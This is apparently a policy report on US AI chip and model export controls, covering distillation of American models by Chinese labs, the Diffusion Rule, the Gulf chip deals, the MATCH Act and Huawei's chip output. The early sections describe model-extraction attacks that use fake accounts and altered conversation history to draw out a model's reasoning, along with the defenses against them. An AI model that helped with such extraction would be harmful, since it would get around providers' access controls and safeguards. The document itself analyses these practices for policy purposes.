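Anthropic has long barred customers in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News (2026)). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it doesn't serve. This excludes Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, even though Anthropic sells to other companies there. A Singapore start-up in which Alibaba holds 40 percent would normally keep its access.

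A Chinese company can control a foreign firm even when its indirect stake is below half. If it owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a software firm in Dubai, its indirect stake in the Dubai firm is 36 percent, but it can control the firm because it has a majority at each step. Anthropic's stated concern is control, so it would have good reason to exclude the Dubai firm. It first has to find out who the owners are, though, and offshore holding companies make this difficult, as they do for data center operators.

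In February 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI and Google also left China off their lists of supported countries, but when Anthropic changed its policy, their published limits depended on a customer's location, not its ownership. A Chinese company's office in Singapore could meet those limits.

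The ownership rule does little by itself to stop distillation, and mostly affects companies that are honest about who owns them. The accused laboratories were already barred, and they allegedly gained access by lying about who they were.

Anthropic has also tried technical defenses. By February it had built systems to detect coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programs fraudsters often used. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. Developers can also hide a statistical watermark in a model's answers, which may later reveal that a rival trained on them. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that defenses of this general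 kind have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Washington's response

The government took its first steps in April 2026. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day, Kratsios told agencies in a memo that the government would share information with AI companies and "explore a range of measures" against the distillers. He also acknowledged that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

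The bill would give officials 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had sold accounts to the attackers. It would create a public list of attackers, have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies vote on adding them to the Entity List, and allow the President to freeze their property. The sanctions are optional, which Just Security considers a strength because the President could bargain over them.

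As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines an attack broadly enough to include extracting a model's capabilities to train another model in breach of terms that forbid this. A French start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained on the answers could therefore count as an attacker. Each developer's terms would help decide whom the government may punish. Lambert notes that academics and small developers once worried about such terms, but that no one had taken action against the small developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim but recommends changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Limiting the bill to fraudulent access would remove most of that risk.

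In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a narrower bill on federal guidance for defending against distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). AI companies want to warn each other about fraudulent accounts, but they have shared little because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar concern about sharing cybersecurity information with a joint statement in 2014, and they could issue another statement without Congress.

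The administration has been slower to impose penalties. In June the White House refrained from adding DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). Zhou wrote that by mid-October the administration still hadn't listed anyone over distillation.

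### Whether existing law applies

Export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. Even if API access counts as an export, which remains unsettled, most of what a distiller collects, such as correct solutions to algebra problems, isn't controlled technology. BIS would have to argue that millions of ordinary answers become controlled when someone gathers them to train a model. Enforcement would also target the wrong company, because the exporter would be Anthropic or OpenAI.

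An Entity List designation targets the company that receives a model's answers, which avoids the question of what each answer contains. BIS listed Z.AI, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. According to the September advisory, the company had still extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips, but it doesn't prevent people from opening accounts under false names.

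Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a more direct fit than trade-secret law, because the distillers allegedly used fraudulent credentials. It is an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and the developer gave them to a paying customer. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring defendants from China to court. Financial sanctions don't require an arrest and could reach the resellers, many of which need banks and cloud providers outside China.

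### Security and self-interest

American developers have a commercial reason to want distillation stopped, since Moonshot sells K3 for much less than competing models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that the American laboratories were "clearly worried", and that their leaders would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models if they didn't see a competitive threat (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

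Anthropic can answer that it turned away paying customers. This is decent evidence that it is sincere, since competitors could pick up those customers. But the revenue was small compared with what the company could lose if cheap models with similar abilities drove down prices, so giving it up doesn't rule out self-interest.

Its security argument is that distilled models keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards, and that Chinese laboratories can pass them to the military. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found published Chinese work on using distilled models for surveillance and cyber operations, and on distilling without detection. Researchers tied to the armed forces and the defense industry wrote much of it. The argument is most convincing for hacking, where even a short lead helps defenders, and weaker for abilities that anyone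 can already get from an open model.

China's charge of a double standard also has some merit. American companies trained their models on text and code from the internet, largely without asking the people who wrote it, and are still defending lawsuits over this. Reading a public web page is different from using 25,000 fake accounts to get around a ban, though that difference may not satisfy writers whose books were used to train Claude.

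Anthropic also cites distillation in defense of chip controls. It says that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress came from American models. It also sees distillation as a further reason to restrict advanced chips, because distilling on a large scale requires them. Any outcome can seem to support this reasoning, since slow Chinese progress can be credited to the controls and fast progress to theft. But if the reasoning is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as safeguards against distillation improve, which outsiders can check. Lambert doubts that companies can ever fully block distillation while they sell API access, and thinks that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

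## Access to American chips and models in other countries

American controls aimed at China also affect what companies in Poland, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia can buy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms in one regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and instead negotiated with governments one at a time, chiefly those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

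### A cap for most of the world

The AI diffusion rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, including allies, with some exceptions. A buyer's access depended on where it was located and where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the three groups into which the rule sorted countries.

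| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | no limit within the group, if the buyer made certain certifications |
| Capped countries | all the rest, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | a national cap, with exceptions |
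| Embargoed countries | Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran | presumption of denial |

Each country's cap was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, equal to about 49,900 H100s (TPP 15,832 each) or about 21,900 of the newer B200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse licenses after that.

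*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion and notes that the allowance had to last through 2027. It describes the cap as shrinking with each new generation of chips, since fewer of the newer chips would provide the same computing power. A capped country would fall behind mainly because others could keep buying.

Buyers had several ways around the cap:

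- **Small orders.** A company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.
- **Government assurances.** A country that reached an agreement with Washington could double its cap.
- **Approved local companies.** A company from a capped country could apply to become a "national validated end user". According to CSIS, it could then have up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents in a country by the end of 2027.
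- **Approved companies from partner countries.** These had no TPP limit, but they could put only 25 percent of their computing power in capped countries, and 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

A single approved company could therefore have more than six times the computing power its country's ordinary cap allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to approved companies would not count against that cap. In exchange, these companies had to accept extensive security checks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named the Emirati company G42 as one likely applicant. G42 would have had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

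The percentage limits mattered most to American cloud companies. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there to exceed Oracle's limit.

### What the rule was meant to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, but could also bring large benefits when vetted organizations ran them securely. The rule therefore let companies obtain more chips if they accepted security conditions.

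According to CSIS, a second purpose was to leave fewer spare chips around the world that could reach China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that officials also wanted other countries to depend on American systems before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

Those aims conflict, since a country that can't get enough American chips has a reason to look elsewhere. CSIS thought some capped countries might together build less powerful AI systems of their own to rely less on Washington. It also noted that the control on model weights gave foreign developers a reason to publish them. A model trained in Singapore on controlled American chips, for example, could fall under US export law unless its developer published the weights.

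### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before it came out, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia called it "misguided" and argued that the government had traditionally stayed out of the design and sale of mainstream computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to global restrictions and "onerous" licensing in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). These companies had sales to lose, but allied governments also complained.

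The rule capped chip exports to 17 of the European Union's 27 members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company would have needed a license, or an exception, to send its chips to a customer in Poland. Two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*.

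Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS suggests that Washington left them out of the top group because it wanted partners that enforced export controls as strictly as it did. That is a reasonable test for an export rule, but it was hard to explain to governments that had expected to be treated as allies.

Malaysia stood to lose the most from the rule. CSIS cites forecasts that its data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 megawatts. The UAE might have gained, because it already needed a license for every advanced chip and the rule would have given it a clear way to get large numbers of them.

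### Eighteen months to rescind a rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon reported that BIS also said the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

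The rule remained in the regulations. The congressional auditor GAO, responding to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that the announcement had only begun the process of rescission. But GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. That finding mattered mostly in principle, because Congress could have rejected the instruction only with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

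BIS had planned to finish rescinding the rule by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule on November 19, as part of its rule on renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that make or store them. BIS also restored the older license requirements for certain groups of countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

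The table shows what this means for a local company that wants 5,000 H200s and has no special approval.

| Buyer | Under the Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | no license, if it made the certifications | no country license |
| Polish company in Poland | license, counted against Poland's cap | no country license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | license, counted against Malaysia's cap | license, with no published cap |
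| Emirati company in the UAE | license, counted against the UAE's cap | license, with no published cap |

The new system is simpler and removes the main European grievance. But it is less predictable for countries that still need licenses, because they can't look up how many chips they are allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security still ranks countries. It says it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by "downgrading the country’s status in the U.S. export control regime", and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list of diversion risks.

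### The Gulf agreements

President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on May 13, 2025, the day his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi he and the UAE's president announced a data center campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Each year's imports would have been about ten times the old national cap.

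Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. The first phase was 18,000 Blackwell-generation GB300s.

The licenses came later and were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. By CSIS's conversion, the old cap for a whole country was about 13,200 GB300s, so each company's limit was more than two and a half times that.

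As an approved company under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have applied for the equivalent of roughly 71,000 GB300s by the end of 2026 and 84,400 by the end of 2027. The November 2025 license was therefore not obviously more generous than the rule, which the administration had called a burden on exports. The 100,000 chips a year in the reported agreement would have been more generous, if BIS approved them.

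**Security.** The Commerce Department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not give the terms in its announcement. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The main worries are that someone will move chips to China or rent them to Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule addresses renting, since it applies to data centers in both Abu Dhabi and Johor.

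**Investment.** The UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, which its crown prince later said would rise to almost $1 trillion. These totals cover much more than AI and are promises of future spending, so they are a poor measure of what the United States has received for the chips.

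Microsoft has given one of the clearer figures for chip deliveries, saying in November 2025 that it had assembled the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. By total processing performance, that is about 6,800 H100s, or 14 percent of the old national cap. Microsoft had also received licenses in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. A license for G42 or Humain shows only how many chips the company may buy, not how many have arrived.

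Supporters of these agreements argue that Gulf governments have money and cheap energy and will build large data centers anyway, so the United States is better off if American companies supply and run them. Opponents worry about putting so much computing power in countries that also have close ties to China. The United States can refuse to export more chips if a government breaks its promises, but it can't easily take back those already installed. Licensing chips in smaller batches helps, because BIS can check how the first ones are used before it approves more.

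### Exporting complete AI systems

The administration also wanted to promote exports. It released an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Trump signed three executive orders with it, which are listed in Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One of the orders, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and "governance models".

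The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could buy a working system from one group instead of negotiating separately with a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer. The government would help selected groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

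The program doesn't waive export controls, so companies still need any required licenses. Its main attraction for a poorer country may be the financing, since many governments could afford far fewer chips than the Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000. Signed contracts and installed equipment are better measures of the program's progress than invitations to submit proposals.

### Why Washington needs other governments

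American companies design the leading AI chips but depend on foreign companies to make them. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside those processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes equipment for other steps in chipmaking.

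If one of these countries sold freely to China, it could undo much of what American controls achieve. China could buy the memory for its own AI chips from Korea or have a Taiwanese foundry manufacture Huawei's designs. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule against such sales, but investigators need help from local companies and governments to enforce it.

The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* reports that the Netherlands bans EUV exports to China and requires licenses for some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023. The remaining DUV sales matter because a manufacturer can print finer patterns with an older machine by exposing the same layer several times. This is slower and wastes more chips, but China's largest foundry, SMIC,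 has made advanced processors this way.

Maintenance is the larger gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service advanced equipment in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from specialist engineers, so a ban on servicing could reduce China's output even if China had already bought every machine it needed.

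### How the MATCH Act would press allies

The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to close these gaps. US agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers, and Commerce would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls, mainly with the Netherlands and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

The controls would put some equipment off limits to every company in China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* also names five Chinese chipmakers (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) whose factories would lose all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. A March 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have required agencies to update the controls every year.

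If an ally didn't act in time, Commerce would expand the foreign direct product rule to apply American controls to that ally's companies. The threat is credible because foreign machines often contain American technology. ASML, for instance, makes some of its light sources in San Diego. Such pressure would give allies a reason to replace American parts, though that could take many years for equipment this complex.

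The Dutch government campaigned against the bill, calling such reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands wanted to stop the bill from passing (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it". He said his priority was to remove the measure from the defense bill, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

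Sjoerdsma also took the issue to other European governments. He warned that the bill would damage European industry (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). By December 1, several large EU countries and the European Commission were backing the Dutch, and Brussels was weighing retaliation (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026). The defense bill text that House Republicans released on December 8 still included the MATCH Act, though in a softened form.

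Both sides have commercial interests. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the bill's sponsors want to stop foreign suppliers from filling orders that American toolmakers have to refuse. ASML would lose Chinese revenue, but the Dutch already ban EUV exports, so their dispute with Washington is partly over who decides what Dutch firms may export. The bill's supporters have a good point that voluntary alignment has left the servicing gap open for years. Compelling allies to align could close it sooner, but with some damage to the cooperation that enforcement depends on.

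### After the June shutdown

Foreign customers learned in June 2026 that the US government could also cut off their access to a model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, so it could give users almost no warning. The law firm questioned whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that might suddenly become unavailable. It advised them to review their contracts and plan for losing a model they depend on.

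Legion, the American company that sued over the order, said its business was significantly hurt when its Canadian teams lost access. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interpreted as an effort to comply. If this information lets Anthropic identify foreign users, it could respond to another order by cutting off only them, which would reduce the disruption for Americans but not for anyone else.

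Some of the largest government plans for domestic AI predate the shutdown, which makes them harder to read as a response to it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would seek to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing centers. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models' weights. A government that expands such a program now may be responding to the shutdown, the chip rules, or neither. Public purchasing is also slow, so a contract that officials began planning in June might not have produced any spending by December.

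An open-weight model protects a customer better than a contract does, because a letter to the developer can't withdraw weights the customer already has. But the customer still needs chips to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and an H200 holds 141 gigabytes. A bank in Jakarta would need ten H200s just to store the model, and in practice two eight-chip servers to run it. If the bank is Indonesian, its supplier now needs an American license for those servers.

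### Would buyers turn to China?

Critics of the controls have long argued that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones. David Sacks used a version of this argument to defend sales to China itself. The argument is plausible in the long run, because software can tie customers to Huawei as well as to Nvidia.

Early evidence that China is exporting AI chips is weak. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia and couldn't replace it abroad in the short term. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. The UAE alone hoped to import more than twice that many chips from Nvidia each year.

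Announcements need checking. In May 2025, for example, a Malaysian deputy minister said her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors in a national project, and Sacks cited this as a warning. The deputy minister's office withdrew the statement a day later.

Chinese chips may sell poorly abroad for reasons other than weak demand. China has too few for its own developers, so Huawei has little to export. Washington has also discouraged customers. On the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate American law and lead to fines or prison (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). A Thai data center that liked Huawei's price might still have avoided its chips because of that warning. The sales figures are from 2025, and Huawei could become a larger exporter as its production grows.

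So far the argument is stronger for models than for chips. Chinese developers don't need spare factory capacity to supply another country with an open-weight model, and a foreign customer can start using one the same day. CSIS expected American restrictions to push countries toward open models and make China their leading supplier. But a download brings the developer no revenue, and the customer may well run the model on Nvidia chips, in which case Nvidia keeps a customer even though an American developer loses one.

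## China's response and the measured effects on competition

Beijing has responded to the American controls by steering Chinese buyers toward domestic chips and restricting minerals that foreign manufacturers need. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models, though they have much less computing power than their American competitors. Most estimates from the first half of 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the American frontier. Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, is on course to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

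### Keeping Nvidia out

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed sales again in the summer of 2025. In September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. The same month, the market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

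China's strictest measure required new data centers with any state funding to use domestic AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021, so the ban covers a large part of the market. It gives Huawei and its domestic competitors customers who can't go back to Nvidia even if the US loosens its export controls.

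The ban means those data centers now have to use weaker chips. Beijing was less strict with big private companies, some of which got conditional approval to buy the H200. Officials probably didn't want to handicap the firms that compete most directly with American developers.

### Rare earths for subsidiaries

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025. In October it greatly expanded those controls and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

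The October rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A product made outside China could have needed a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, or $5,000 worth in a $5 million machine. China also planned to review applications case by case when the buyer made advanced chips, so the rules could have affected the Taiwanese and Korean factories that supply Nvidia.

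Beijing announced these rules ten days after BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect. The Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to the Federal Register text, BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another faces the restrictions. The rule would not have covered Honor, because Huawei sold its entire stake.

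After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, each side suspended its newest controls for a year. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, after about six weeks, and China paused its October controls. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, which effectively removed some controls dating from 2023. BIS had written the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, so the suspension let them do so for another year.

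On November 9, 2026, with the truce due to expire, China extended its pause until January 10, 2027. The US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its own suspension to the same date (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Ten days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. They were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

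Beijing could easily have retaliated for the new rule by letting a separate suspension of its restrictions on critical minerals lapse. The suspension was due to expire on November 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026), but China's Commerce Ministry extended it by two months. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation. The timing is consistent with that, though such a short extension also preserves the threat of renewed restrictions. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce. If BIS does nothing before January 10, the Affiliates Rule comes back into force automatically.

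### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many of its Ascend AI chips it makes, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler gave Congress the lowest estimate, a maximum of 200,000. An early Epoch AI analysis cited press reports that Huawei's target was 400,000. In a later study, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000.

Foreign parts may explain some of the difference. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through a shell company and stockpiled the memory before US memory controls took effect. Huawei could therefore assemble many more chips than an estimate of Chinese factories' capacity would suggest.

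For 2026, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million chips by asking how much memory Huawei could get from each source.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

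*The Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This agrees with Epoch AI's total, but the agreement is limited confirmation because half of that total is itself a reported Huawei target. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making this memory in volume and that Huawei had not named the supplier of its own high-bandwidth memory.

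Huawei's chips provide more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit has sold about 470,000 AI chips to date, Baidu's 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000, but most of these are much weaker than Huawei's. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, which compiled them from outside analysts' estimates, so the two sources' Huawei figures are not independent.

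### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend 950 imply a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The chip comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
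| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

The 950PR has more than three times the H20's TPP but only 40 percent of its memory bandwidth. For a single user of the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, it could produce at most 23 tokens per second, compared with 57 on an H20. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. The company saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answers.

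Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then provide 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent given the uncertainty in both estimates.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system has nearly twice the TPP, but it fills 16 racks instead of one. Huawei plans to ship a system with up to 8,192 chips this year. At that size, chips at opposite ends have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

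Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Memory and manufacturing yield

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect. That is enough for roughly 1.6 million chips with 128 gigabytes each, before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory production will then matter much more, especially at CXMT, the country's largest memory maker.

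Yield, the share of dies that work, is the other problem. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the formula gives these results for larger dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
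|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size possible | 800 | 12% |

The 70 percent figure is an assumption, but the pattern explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newer chip, the 950. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

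Even with these yields, SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At a 35 percent yield, about 49 of them work, enough for 24 chips with two dies each. A third of SMIC's capacity could therefore supply dies for nearly 6 million chips a year, four times Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will produce. SemiAnalysis's higher figures for potential output may be consistent with Epoch AI's, because SemiAnalysis counts processor dies and Epoch AI counts finished chips.

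Manufacturing is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer production to the finished product, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes (The AI Track, *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*). In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but acknowledged that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

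More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 to 1. In 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for an advantage of about 100 to 1. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei's output that year would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

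### The gap in computing power

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates China's disadvantage in one respect, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. After the Super Micro charges of March 2026, ChinaTalk estimated a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
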